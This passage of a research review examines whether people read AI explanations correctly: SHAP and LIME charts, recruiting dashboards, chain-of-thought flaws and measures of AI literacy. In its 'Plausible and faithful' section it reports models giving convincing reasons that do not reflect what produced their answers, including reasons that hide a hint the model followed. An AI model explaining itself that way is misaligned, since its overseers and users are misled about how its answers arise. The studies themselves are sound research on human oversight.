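Whatever order the facts are added in, the first moves the output away from the baseline, each later one starts where the previous one stopped, and the last brings the output to the model's prediction. The steps therefore add up to 0.35, the difference between the baseline and the prediction, and so do their averages across orders. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, call this property additivity and compare three ways of plotting the facts' shares. A bar chart shows only the signed shares. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the previous one ended, so a reader can follow the sum from baseline to prediction. A force plot puts all the shares on one line, with the positive and negative ones meeting at the predicted value.

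People commonly draw unsupported conclusions from such charts, for example that a steady income makes people repay. The model learned only that applicants with steady incomes had repaid more often. The bar would be +0.30 whether this is because regular wages leave money for the instalments or because people with steady jobs tend to be older, and older borrowers repay more often.

The applicant also cannot conclude that a smaller loan would add 0.10 to her chance. In the table, the output is 0.85 with all three facts and 0.90 with income and record alone, where an average loan replaces her large one, so the gain is only 0.05. The loan's share of −0.10 is larger because it also averages in orders where the model does not yet have her income, although the bank does. A particular smaller loan might raise the output by more or less than 0.05, or even lower it if the model had learned that people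 who borrow very small sums often default.

LIME, another popular attribution method, comes closer to answering her question. It generates many made-up applicants who resemble her, gets the model's output for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the applicants closest to her. Its scores are approximate slopes, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. But LIME scores usually appear as the same kind of bar chart, so a reader has to know the method, which a machine-learning course could teach, to know what the bars measure.

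The chart also doesn't show whether 0.85 is right. Suppose a clerk recorded the applicant's temporary job as permanent. With the correct entry, the model might have given her a chance of 0.30, with shares of −0.20 for income, +0.15 for the record and −0.15 for loan size. Those shares also add up correctly (0.50 − 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.30), so a loan officer can't find the mistake by checking the arithmetic. The officer could still catch it if she knew about the temporary job and wondered why income had such a long positive bar.

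### Data scientists and planted faults

Data scientists should be better placed than anyone to read these charts properly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether they do in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, who described problems they run into when building models, such as missing values, several names for the same category, and columns that repeat the same information. The researchers then planted such faults in 1994 census records, which a model used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions spike at 38.

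Eleven people from the company, all with machine-learning experience, then explored the records and the model with an explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which predicts by adding up a separate curve for each input. Each input's contribution is part of the GAM itself, whereas SHAP reconstructs contributions afterwards. Everyone received a printed tutorial with the basic mathematics. The researchers asked questions that touched on each of six problems and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

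Even with generous scoring, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four of the eleven noticed something wrong with the ages, three noticed the repeated column, and one noticed the duplicated category names. Ten saw that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but they hardly needed the chart to see that. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One admitted not knowing the reason for the spike at age 38 but concluded that it "makes sense".

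The repeated column is an example of what technical knowledge could contribute. The records gave each person's education twice, once in words and once as a number. If a model relies equally on two such columns, a Shapley attribution splits the credit between them, so an input that would have had one bar of 0.20 appears as two bars of 0.10 and may rank below inputs that matter less. To recognize this, a reader has to know how the method splits credit and notice that the two columns hold the same information.

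Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw the correct charts, and the others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. All participants had access to a tutorial.

When the researchers asked what the score axis meant on a chart for a single prediction, 5.6 per cent of respondents described it accurately and 16.4 per cent were partly right. Another 23.4 per cent just repeated the axis title. The remaining 54.6 per cent did not understand the chart, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true answers. For charts that summarised the whole model, 1.9 per cent described the axis accurately.

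People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used the GAM. But few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and those who saw scrambled charts rated the model just as ready for use as the others did. Only 18.3 per cent of all participants rated its readiness low.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, did somewhat better on four factual questions about the charts. Longer experience and higher scores were each associated with less willingness to deploy the model. But experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27), and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. Individuals also varied a great deal. One participant with two months' experience was worried by the spike in the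 late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in a scrambled chart.

The survey had no lay group, so it cannot show whether specialists read these charts better than other people, but it does show that an AI background does not guarantee a correct reading. The estimate may be somewhat pessimistic because some of the participants may have been careless. The researchers recruited partly through social media and discarded 56 of 253 responses for gibberish or copied text, and some careless responses may have remained.

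### When the charts make specialists worse

Even if specialists misread the charts, they might still have been better off with them than without them. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this with 119 machine-learning practitioners, who answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar set of census records. A control group worked in an ordinary programming notebook with optional hints, and had to find or write code for most of what they wanted to see. The other four groups had SHAP charts, GAM charts, or one of two interactive dashboards that used the same methods.

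The control group got 59 per cent of the questions right, while the groups with explanation tools got between 41 and 44 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 40 per cent, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The control group also took much longer, about 20 minutes on the researchers' measure, compared with three to five minutes for the others.

In one question that shows what went wrong, participants with the tools had to work out the model's prediction for one person from an attribution with the prediction cropped out. The correct approach was to add up the shares, as in the loan example. The positive shares outweighed the negative ones, so the model had predicted a high income. A tempting wrong answer was based on the large negative bar for the intercept, which is a GAM's version of the baseline.

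Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that the tools encouraged *satisficing*, settling for an answer that looks good enough. Experience with machine learning or with the tools did not make satisficing less likely, although people who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the answer suggested by a quick glance at the chart. Experience explained only about 9 per cent of the variation. Interactive features did not help either, and participants found the dashboards tiring to use.

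The researchers wrote several of the wrong options to appeal to common shortcuts, so the scores probably understate how well practitioners do in everyday work. But everyone faced the same options and was randomly assigned to a group, so the gap of 15 to 18 points is hard to dismiss. The gap also bears on the case for teaching. The control group was, on average, no more skilled than the others but answered more questions correctly, so many of the people with charts could presumably have done so too if they had worked as hard. Their low scores seem to reflect a failure to use their skills more than a lack of skill.

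### What lay readers add to the chart

Lay readers can usually pick out the longest bar in a chart. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also recognise what a chart leaves out. They recruited 200 people online, 79 per cent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms, and showed them explanations of models that predict disease. Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. For a chart of each input's overall importance, one statement said which input mattered most, which readers could check against the bars. The other said that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The correct answer was "impossible to infer", because the chart showed how much each input mattered overall but not whether it raised or lowered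 the risk.

In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants correctly judged 68 per cent of the statements that importance charts could settle, compared with 53 per cent for counterfactuals and 50 per cent for displays of the model's structure. But they did much worse on statements the importance charts could not settle, and those who read too much into a chart were more confident than those who saw its limits. Counterfactuals were harder to understand, but people over-interpreted them less. The researchers conclude that an easy chart can be more misleading than a difficult one because people who understand it easily do not notice its limits.

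The newest comparison gives little support for the idea that people who know more about AI are less likely to read too much into feature attributions. Collaris and colleagues ran two online experiments with 546 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who read charts for a model that predicts house prices in Boston. Each person answered nine questions about each of two chart types. Participants did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots. They did worse with force plots in the first experiment, and a redesigned version brought no clear improvement.

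Collaris and colleagues also asked what would happen to the predicted price if a given input increased. Participants could not tell from the chart alone, for the same reason that the loan applicant could not count on gaining 0.10 from a smaller loan. Yet 91 per cent said the price would rise or fall. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper, which may be true of houses but not of the model.

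The researchers had expected people with more AI knowledge to benefit more from the more elaborate charts. In the first experiment, AI knowledge had no detectable effect on scores. In the pooled data, people who reported more AI knowledge found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. The drop was small, and most participants were not data scientists, so the result is little evidence about the effect of professional training. But the sample was large enough to detect a sizeable advantage from knowing something about AI, and none appeared.

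*Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared charts with written explanations of a model's predictions and found strong differences between expert and lay users. Lay users preferred the charts but understood significantly less with them, so their preference is a poor basis for choosing a format. Combining chart and text improved understanding over the chart alone, particularly for lay users, and was no harder to use. Experts may therefore have an advantage with some charts that a few sentences of text can partly offset.

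### HR managers and the recruiting dashboard

Unlike these studies, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) showed the same people a screen without explanations and then one with them, and compared participants with different levels of AI literacy. The participants were 410 human-resources managers in Germany. Kalff and Simbeck rebuilt part of a recruiting dashboard that a software company advertises. The dashboard ranks job applicants and gives each a grade and a "skill match" without any reasons. The ranking looks odd because the top candidate has an A grade but a much lower skill match than the people below.

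Every manager judged this plain version first. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly assigned each of them to one of three versions with an added explanation:

- *Important features* named the factors behind the ranking but not how strongly each one counted.
- *Counterfactuals* appeared under the heading "What if?".
- *Model criteria* described what the system generally looks for when it ranks people.

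The managers rated their own AI literacy on fifteen items, such as whether they could explain how machine learning works at a general level. Kalff and Simbeck divided the scale into three equal parts, which put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium group and 134 in the high group. For each dashboard, managers then gave five ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. They also judged five factual statements, for example that the person in second place had more suitable skills, by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Kalff and Simbeck used the number of correct answers as the measure of objective understanding.

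All three explanations raised the average ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The rise was statistically significant for managers with medium or high literacy but not for those with low literacy. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that people need some prior knowledge before an explanation improves their view of a dashboard. Their evidence for this is limited, because they tested each group separately and did not test whether the gains differed between groups. The low-literacy group's ratings also rose, by 0.2 to 0.3 points according to the paper, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the high-literacy group. Only about 30 low-literacy managers saw each explanation, so a real gain of that size could easily miss significance.

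Objective understanding followed a different pattern. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of five before and after the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation added | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
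| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Managers in every group liked the dashboard at least slightly better when it showed the model's criteria, but they understood it less well. Kalff and Simbeck think the detail overwhelmed them. The managers may instead have applied a general description to particular candidates. Someone who reads that the system gives weight to certain skills may think she knows why one applicant came second, although the criteria are not enough to explain that ranking. Participants in the disease study made a similar mistake when they drew conclusions about individuals from a chart of overall importance.

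The only clear improvement was the high-literacy group's gain with important features, and Kalff and Simbeck acknowledge a weakness in this result. All managers saw the same plain dashboard first, so the three high-literacy groups should have started at about the same level. They started at 1.98, 2.29 and 2.48, and the group that started lowest made the large gain. A group that scores low partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time even if nothing has changed, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

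The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the important-features group's gain came from a starting score that was low by chance. If the three high-literacy groups were equal in size, their average starting score was 2.25. Measured from that average, the gain would be 1.10 points instead of 1.37, so chance would explain about a fifth of it. Measured from the highest of the three starting scores, the gain would still be 0.87. The final scores can also be compared directly. High-literacy managers finished at 3.35 with important features, 2.55 with counterfactuals and 2.04 with model criteria. Regression to the mean does not affect this comparison, though chance could have inflated the 3.35.

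Another explanation, a tendency to answer "yes", is harder to rule out. Some of the factual statements concern what a viewer can know from the dashboard, such as "The data foundation is known." Adding a list of important features could change the right answer to some of these from "you can't tell" to "yes". People who readily agree that they have many AI skills may also readily answer "yes", and would then gain points without reading more carefully. The high group's starting score of 1.98 is consistent with this because it is not far above the 1.67 expected from random guessing. Publishing the answers to each statement would help settle this.

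The smaller changes also call for caution because Kalff and Simbeck made nine comparisons of objective understanding. The low group's declines with counterfactuals and model criteria (p-values of about 0.03) would not remain significant after correction for that many tests, but the high group's gain with important features and the medium group's decline with model criteria would. No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so the effect of practice or fatigue is unknown.

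With all three explanations, the managers who rated their AI literacy highest had also started with fewer correct answers than those who rated it lowest. Kalff and Simbeck attribute this partly to overconfidence. The "high literacy" in their table is self-rated, so it may not reflect what these managers knew.

### Which formats reward technical knowledge

The second premise of the case for teaching concerns spotting a model's errors, but these studies mostly measured an easier skill, reading the explanation. Technical knowledge does seem to help with some formats. Experienced practitioners read SHAP and GAM charts more accurately than less experienced ones, and participants of all levels did better with the GAM, whose scores are part of the model's own calculation. Knowledge may also help people read the simple list of important features, if the recruiting result holds up. A replication with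 tested literacy and more even starting scores would be more useful than another new chart design.

Knowledge offers much less protection against reading a Shapley value as a prediction of what would happen if the input changed. The bars look like such predictions, and neither a degree nor some knowledge of AI seems to stop people from using them that way. General model criteria lowered understanding among managers at every level of self-rated literacy. Collaris and colleagues found no advantage of force plots for any type of reader.

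Counterfactuals address the question that Shapley bars leave open, but readers have to reason about a situation that did not happen. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, the 288 participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations. Yet counterfactuals improved their accuracy, because people followed the AI more often when it was right. Attribution charts did not improve accuracy. The experiment did not compare people with and without an AI background, so it does not show whether training would make counterfactuals easier to understand.

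The planted faults come closest to testing the premise, because finding them means noticing that something is wrong with a model. Most data scientists missed most of them, even with the tutorial. Some who missed the false ages had probably seen the spike and explained it away. A chart can impress specialists, as raw figures impressed the AI students whom Ehsan and colleagues studied. In the practitioner experiment, people who had to investigate for themselves did better than those who had a chart. Training probably gives people part of the ability that the premise requires. The evidence is weaker for the third premise, that they use this ability when shown a finished chart.

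Designers could also try to prevent misreadings without training anyone. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that one supplies what the other leaves out. For example, a loan officer might see a counterfactual beside the attribution bars, so she would not have to guess from a bar of −0.10 how a smaller loan would change the prediction. A designer or a language model could also add a sentence under the chart saying that the bars do not predict the effect of changing an input.

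## Explanations written in words

People can read a sentence under a chart without knowing how an attribution method works. In the robot experiment, both students and crowd workers preferred the robot that gave reasons in everyday language. But written explanations weaken the first premise of the case for teaching, that an explanation looks different when the model is right and when it is wrong. When a clerk recorded a temporary job as permanent, the loan officer could at least see an oddly long bar for income. A language model routinely produces fluent, orderly reasons, and they may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

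### Plausible and faithful

A rationale is *plausible* if readers find it a convincing reason for the answer, and *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. A rationale can be one without the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. Someone who saw only one of the answers could easily have noticed nothing wrong. The researchers have preliminary evidence that the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. If so, neither argument describes what produced the answer.

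The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes other experiments, in which researchers tried to influence a model's answer by reordering the options of a multiple-choice question or adding a hint about the answer. Models often followed the cue and then gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention it.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant because of her postcode. If the rationale gives the postcode as the reason, it is faithful, and the loan officer can see that the decision is a bad one. If the rationale cites her short employment history, and her history really is short, the officer can check it against the file and find no mistake, even though it is unfaithful.

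Even an unfaithful rationale can help a reader spot a wrong answer, because it contains claims the reader can check. A sum may be wrong, or one sentence may contradict another, as evaluators noticed in the lending field experiment. The first premise therefore holds only for some rationales. Someone who knew about the paired questions could also ask a chatbot the same thing both ways round. That would be worth teaching, but it is a way to test the model and has little to do with reading its explanations.

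### Text beside a chart

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* measured how much people's impressions improve when a language model explains a chart in words. Its 128 participants, recruited through a website for paid studies, rated each of seven charts both with and without text from GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts included highlighted words in a biography, a SHAP plot of one patient's mortality risk, and a heat map of a circuit board with a suspected fault. Each text explained the AI's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it and what it showed in this case, then added an analogy and a practical implication. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model being explained works and one about trusting its prediction.

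The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, least for the biography (0.19 points) and most for the circuit board (0.53).

The researchers also asked how often participants used explanation tools and how often they used AI in everyday life. With each step up the frequency scale for explanation tools, participants' gains from the text were about 0.16 points smaller in perceived understanding and 0.13 points smaller in perceived trust. Everyday AI use showed the opposite pattern for trust, with a gain about 0.19 points larger per step. Perceived understanding also tended to rise more among frequent AI users, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

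A plausible reading is that people who work with SHAP plots already know what the chart shows, so the text adds little, while people who use chatbots every day have grown used to accepting such text. If so, a study that asked only about "AI experience" would combine people whom the text affects in opposite ways, and might find no effect. Studies should therefore ask about familiarity with AI and technical knowledge of it separately.

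The evidence for this reading is fairly weak. The analyses were exploratory, and 59 per cent of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly many for a general sample, and some of them may have been thinking of chatbots. Frequent tool users also tended to give higher ratings overall, so their ratings had less room to rise on a five-point scale.

A larger limitation is that the researchers did not measure objective understanding or reliance, so the extra trust might have led to better decisions, worse ones or no change.

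The ratings may not reflect comprehension. The prompt asked the language model to include any relevant accuracy improvements, and the text for the circuit board stated that such heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which is a reason to trust the system even for someone who learned nothing about the chart. Each text had six parts, but participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier run with 63 other people, texts from the older GPT-4o raised the ratings by at least as much (0.43 and 0.30 points), so the ratings may not be very sensitive to the quality of the text.

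Nearly all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. People may have trusted the prediction more because they understood it better, but a text that only made them feel informed would produce the same pattern. The researchers caution that the analysis does not establish a cause.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people with higher AI literacy relied more on a conversational AI's advice after talking with it, even when the researchers controlled for their initial opinions. The association was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.18), and AI literacy is broader than daily use, but the finding is another sign that knowing AI well does not necessarily make people harder to persuade.

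### Reasons that readers share

People may also favour a rationale because it appeals to their own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with an AI's decision from agreement with its reasons. The 121 participants, from the US and UK, completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors, and chose the advisor they would want to ask about such a decision.

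One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation. For a participant who valued caring for friends above personal success, the replies were as follows:

- One advisor recommended the party, because the friend needed support.
- Another recommended the party, because managing both commitments would strengthen the participant's reputation.
- A third recommended staying home, because a friendship lasts better if nobody turns up exhausted.

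Across the dilemmas, 40 per cent of participants' choices went to the advisor that shared their values but recommended the other option, 31 per cent to the advisor that matched both their values and their decision, and 29 per cent to the one that matched only their decision.

This preference faded when participants picked advisors for new tasks without seeing any replies. Many wanted no advisor, and the share who declined rose with the amount of control the AI would have, from 12 per cent for consulting an advisor to 27 per cent for letting it draft a message and 38 per cent for letting it act for them. People can evidently like an AI's reasons without wanting it to decide for them. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment cannot measure how well participants told good advice from bad.

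The way the researchers made the replies is more directly relevant to the first premise. They had GPT-5.5 write four replies to each dilemma, arguing for each option from each of the two competing values. A different language model rated how persuasive the replies were. Replies that argued from the value one would expect averaged 4.06 out of 5, and those that argued from the opposing value averaged 4.00. A reader who judged by the quality of the argument would have had almost no reason to prefer either kind.

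Human checkers correctly identified the recommended option in 98 per cent of cases and the underlying value in 94 per cent. But when two replies recommended the same option for different reasons, the checkers rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5. People seem to notice differences in reasoning less when the conclusion is the same.

Participants rated their own AI literacy, so the experiment could have shown whether it changes how people weigh reasons. An exploratory analysis sorted them into three groups, with 38 people scoring below 5 on a seven-point scale, 58 scoring from 5 to just under 6, and 25 scoring 6 or above. However, the paper gives no results for these groups. It does break down participants' choices by how strongly they held their values, and those who held them more strongly more often declined to consult an advisor or let one draft for them.

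Results by band would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the scale adds together everyday familiarity and something closer to knowledge. It includes one question about how often people use generative AI and another about how well they know its limitations. In the chart experiment, familiarity and knowledge seemed to have opposite effects. No question measures whether a person can judge a rationale, and self-rated skill is different from the resistance that training against AI persuasion tries to build.

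### Spotting a flawed step

Many current models write out a series of reasoning steps, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In principle this gives a reader more to check than a short rationale does. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people find flaws in such reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers saw an image with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added a detail that was not in the scene. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

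The table gives the percentage of participants who said that it did. A verdict is "right" if it matches the label in the collection the scenes came from.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

Participants caught most contradictions and invented details but missed about 60 per cent of the missing steps. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to work out for themselves that a step is missing. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Yet omissions were the most common error the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

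Participants reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they were hardly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. With a right verdict, 55 per cent reported an error in the contradictory reasoning and 4 per cent in the sound reasoning, a gap of 51 points. With a wrong verdict, the gap was 55 points. For reasoning with missing steps, the gap fell from 27 points to 21 when the verdict was wrong. A wrong verdict seems to have made people more suspicious of all the reasoning rather than more careful in reading it.

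Participants also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded more certain, in 40.5 per cent of cases when it used words such as "definitely", compared with 50.4 per cent when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, although the effect was largest when the reasoning had missing steps. Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who caught it rated their trust at 1.99.

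The researchers asked directly about errors, so these results are better evidence of whether people can find flaws than of whether they would look for them. The researchers did not measure AI literacy in any detail, so it is unknown whether people with technical training would have found more. Describing the types of error might also help people, since it helped a model given the same task. The model caught 31 per cent of missing steps with a general prompt and 79 per cent with a prompt that described the types of error, with no more false alarms. A list of error types would be easy to teach, but nobody has yet tried it with these materials.

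Readers sometimes know exactly what an AI's reasoning leaves out. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers and paid them a small amount for each correct decision. Participants decided on each candidate alone, then again after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the first 20 rounds, both they and the AI saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, the most important of the three, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

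In those later rounds, people who saw only the recommendation agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed 81.3 per cent of the time with a short version and 81.7 per cent with a long one. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by only 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. The loss is small, but people who knew exactly what was missing should not have lost anything. Participants had also taken a short test of AI knowledge, which the researchers used to check that the groups were alike. Splitting the results by that score would show whether tested literacy offers any protection.

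### Working out what caused a step

To understand how a model reached its answer, a reader has to work out which steps influenced the later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took the reasoning that two models produced for simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again after each deletion. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced the original. They then showed people the reasoning with four earlier sentences marked and asked them to pick the only one that had influenced the later sentence.

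In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find the earlier sentence that led the model to state that each sprint is 60 metres. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else. An obvious but wrong choice is the sentence that restates the problem and gives the length of each sprint.

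The 80 participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. The best of them scored 48 per cent. Taking longer over a question did not help. Even when at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time.

Levy and colleagues also compared participants by background, which is the closest thing to a comparison of trained and untrained readers. Participants with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering and mathematics scored 28 per cent, and others scored 30 per cent. Those already familiar with this kind of reasoning text scored 29 per cent, and those unfamiliar with it scored 30 per cent. How often people used AI made no detectable difference either.

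These comparisons do not settle whether an AI background helps. A chemist or a civil engineer may know nothing about language models, and only 12 participants were new to reasoning text. A test is also unlikely to show that one group is better when nearly everyone is close to guessing. Participants judged what shaped the next sentence, not what caused the final answer. The models solved every problem, so there were no wrong answers to detect.

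Levy and colleagues' experiment suggests a limit on what training could achieve. By deleting sentences and running the model again, they found that a harmless remark can matter more than the sentence that contains the relevant fact. Nothing in the text marks such a remark, and an ordinary user cannot run this test. A course could teach people that the text is not a transcript of the computation, but that would mainly give them a reason for caution.

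### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how well people with and without an AI background read a model's reasoning steps, though several came close and could have done so.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 people recruited through university classes tried to find and classify errors planted in reasoning. The researchers asked about technical familiarity beforehand, but only as background information. *ReTrace* (2025) tested new ways to display reasoning on 18 people, 11 of them from computer science and engineering. That mix suits a comparison by technical background, but the groups are too small to detect anything but a very large difference.

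*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) screened students for its main experiment with six maths problems, each accompanied by a model's answer and justification. Students had to judge the answer and find the faulty step if there was one, and only those who got at least five problems right could take part. This ensured that participants could do the task, but it also excluded many of the people who might benefit from a lesson, so the experiment can't show whether a lesson would help them.

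Even experienced readers can struggle to check a model's written reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) surveyed nine people who rated their familiarity with reasoning models at 6.7 out of 7 on average, and gave them a flawed example to diagnose. Several complained that the reasoning was too long or lacked a summary. Four could not trace the conclusions back to their premises, partly because the model kept revising what it had written. To check a doubtful step, some searched the web or relied on what they already knew about the subject, neither of which requires a background in AI.

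One of the nine looked for errors where the reasoning repeats itself, a method that does depend on experience with these models. If repetition often accompanies wrong answers, it is the kind of sign that the first premise requires, and people could learn it in a short lesson. Researchers could check this on a large set of answers before teaching it.

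## Self-rated literacy, tested literacy and reliance on wrong advice

Few of the experiments on written reasoning compared readers by how much they knew about AI. Several studies of AI advice have made that comparison, based on the knowledge people already had. If AI knowledge protects people, those who know more should be better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers usually measure this knowledge with self-ratings or scored tests.

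### Questionnaires and tests

The recruiting managers in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment rated their own AI literacy on SNAIL, a questionnaire for people who are not AI experts. Its items fall into three groups, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave all 31 items to 246 people in the United States. On a seven-point scale, people rated themselves 5.0 on average for both critical appraisal and practical application, but only 3.8 for technical understanding. Scores for appraisal and application correlated at 0.81, which suggests that the two groups of items measure nearly the same thing, perhaps a general ease with AI. MAILS adds items on related abilities, such as noticing when an AI is influencing one's decisions.

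In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) wrote two AI literacy tests with right and wrong answers. For the longer test, they drew up 47 questions from research and teaching materials on AI and digital literacy, then cut them to 25 after feedback from data scientists, programmers and a chatbot. The questions cover where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. For the shorter test, they described Long and Magerko's seventeen competencies to two chatbots, had each chatbot write a question for every competency, and kept the more representative question of each pair. Undergraduates who took the 25-question test scored 17 on average, with a range of 3 to 24. A high score shows that someone knows facts about AI but doesn't establish that they would notice a wrong output.

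None of the studies in this section gave the same people both a full questionnaire and a full test, so the evidence on how well the two agree is indirect, and most of it is discouraging. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they managed a chatbot during a science task or how well they did on the task. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes a similar problem with a 2006 questionnaire about finding health information online: it measures how competent people feel, and they consistently overrate themselves. The managers who rated their AI literacy highest answered the fewest questions correctly about the plain recruiting dashboard.

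A high self-rating of AI literacy need not come from vanity. A daily chatbot user may be comparing herself with relatives who never use one, while someone who has built models knows how much there is to learn.

Tests can also measure AI literacy poorly if they are too short or too hard. In one large survey, only 25 of 9,016 people correctly answered both factual questions about AI. A quiz like that cannot separate moderately informed people from uninformed ones.

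### A curve with a doubtful end

The survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest attempt to relate AI knowledge to the use of AI advice. In a simulated military task, about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by checking features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the plane was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look at it.

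In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

The researchers combined several measures into an "AI background" index from 0 to 1. The two quiz questions made up a fifth of the index, how much people had heard or read about AI made up two-fifths, and programming experience and use of AI applications made up the rest. Someone could therefore score fairly well by following the news, without the technical training that "AI background" usually implies.

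The researchers expected people with no exposure to AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted. They based this on the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their competence. The results roughly fit this pattern. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent further up, and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

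The fall at the top is less secure than it looks. The estimates come from a fitted curve in which the log-odds of switching change by

1.289x − 1.547x²

where x is the score on the index. This curve peaks at x = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The average score was only 0.23, so the curve was still rising for most participants. The figure of 16 per cent belongs to a score of 1, and nobody in the survey scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the formula gives about 19 per cent, hardly different from the 20 per cent at zero. The unadjusted averages do support some decline, since switching peaked near the average score and then fell and levelled off. But the survey had few people at the upper end, and almost none of them could answer both quiz questions.

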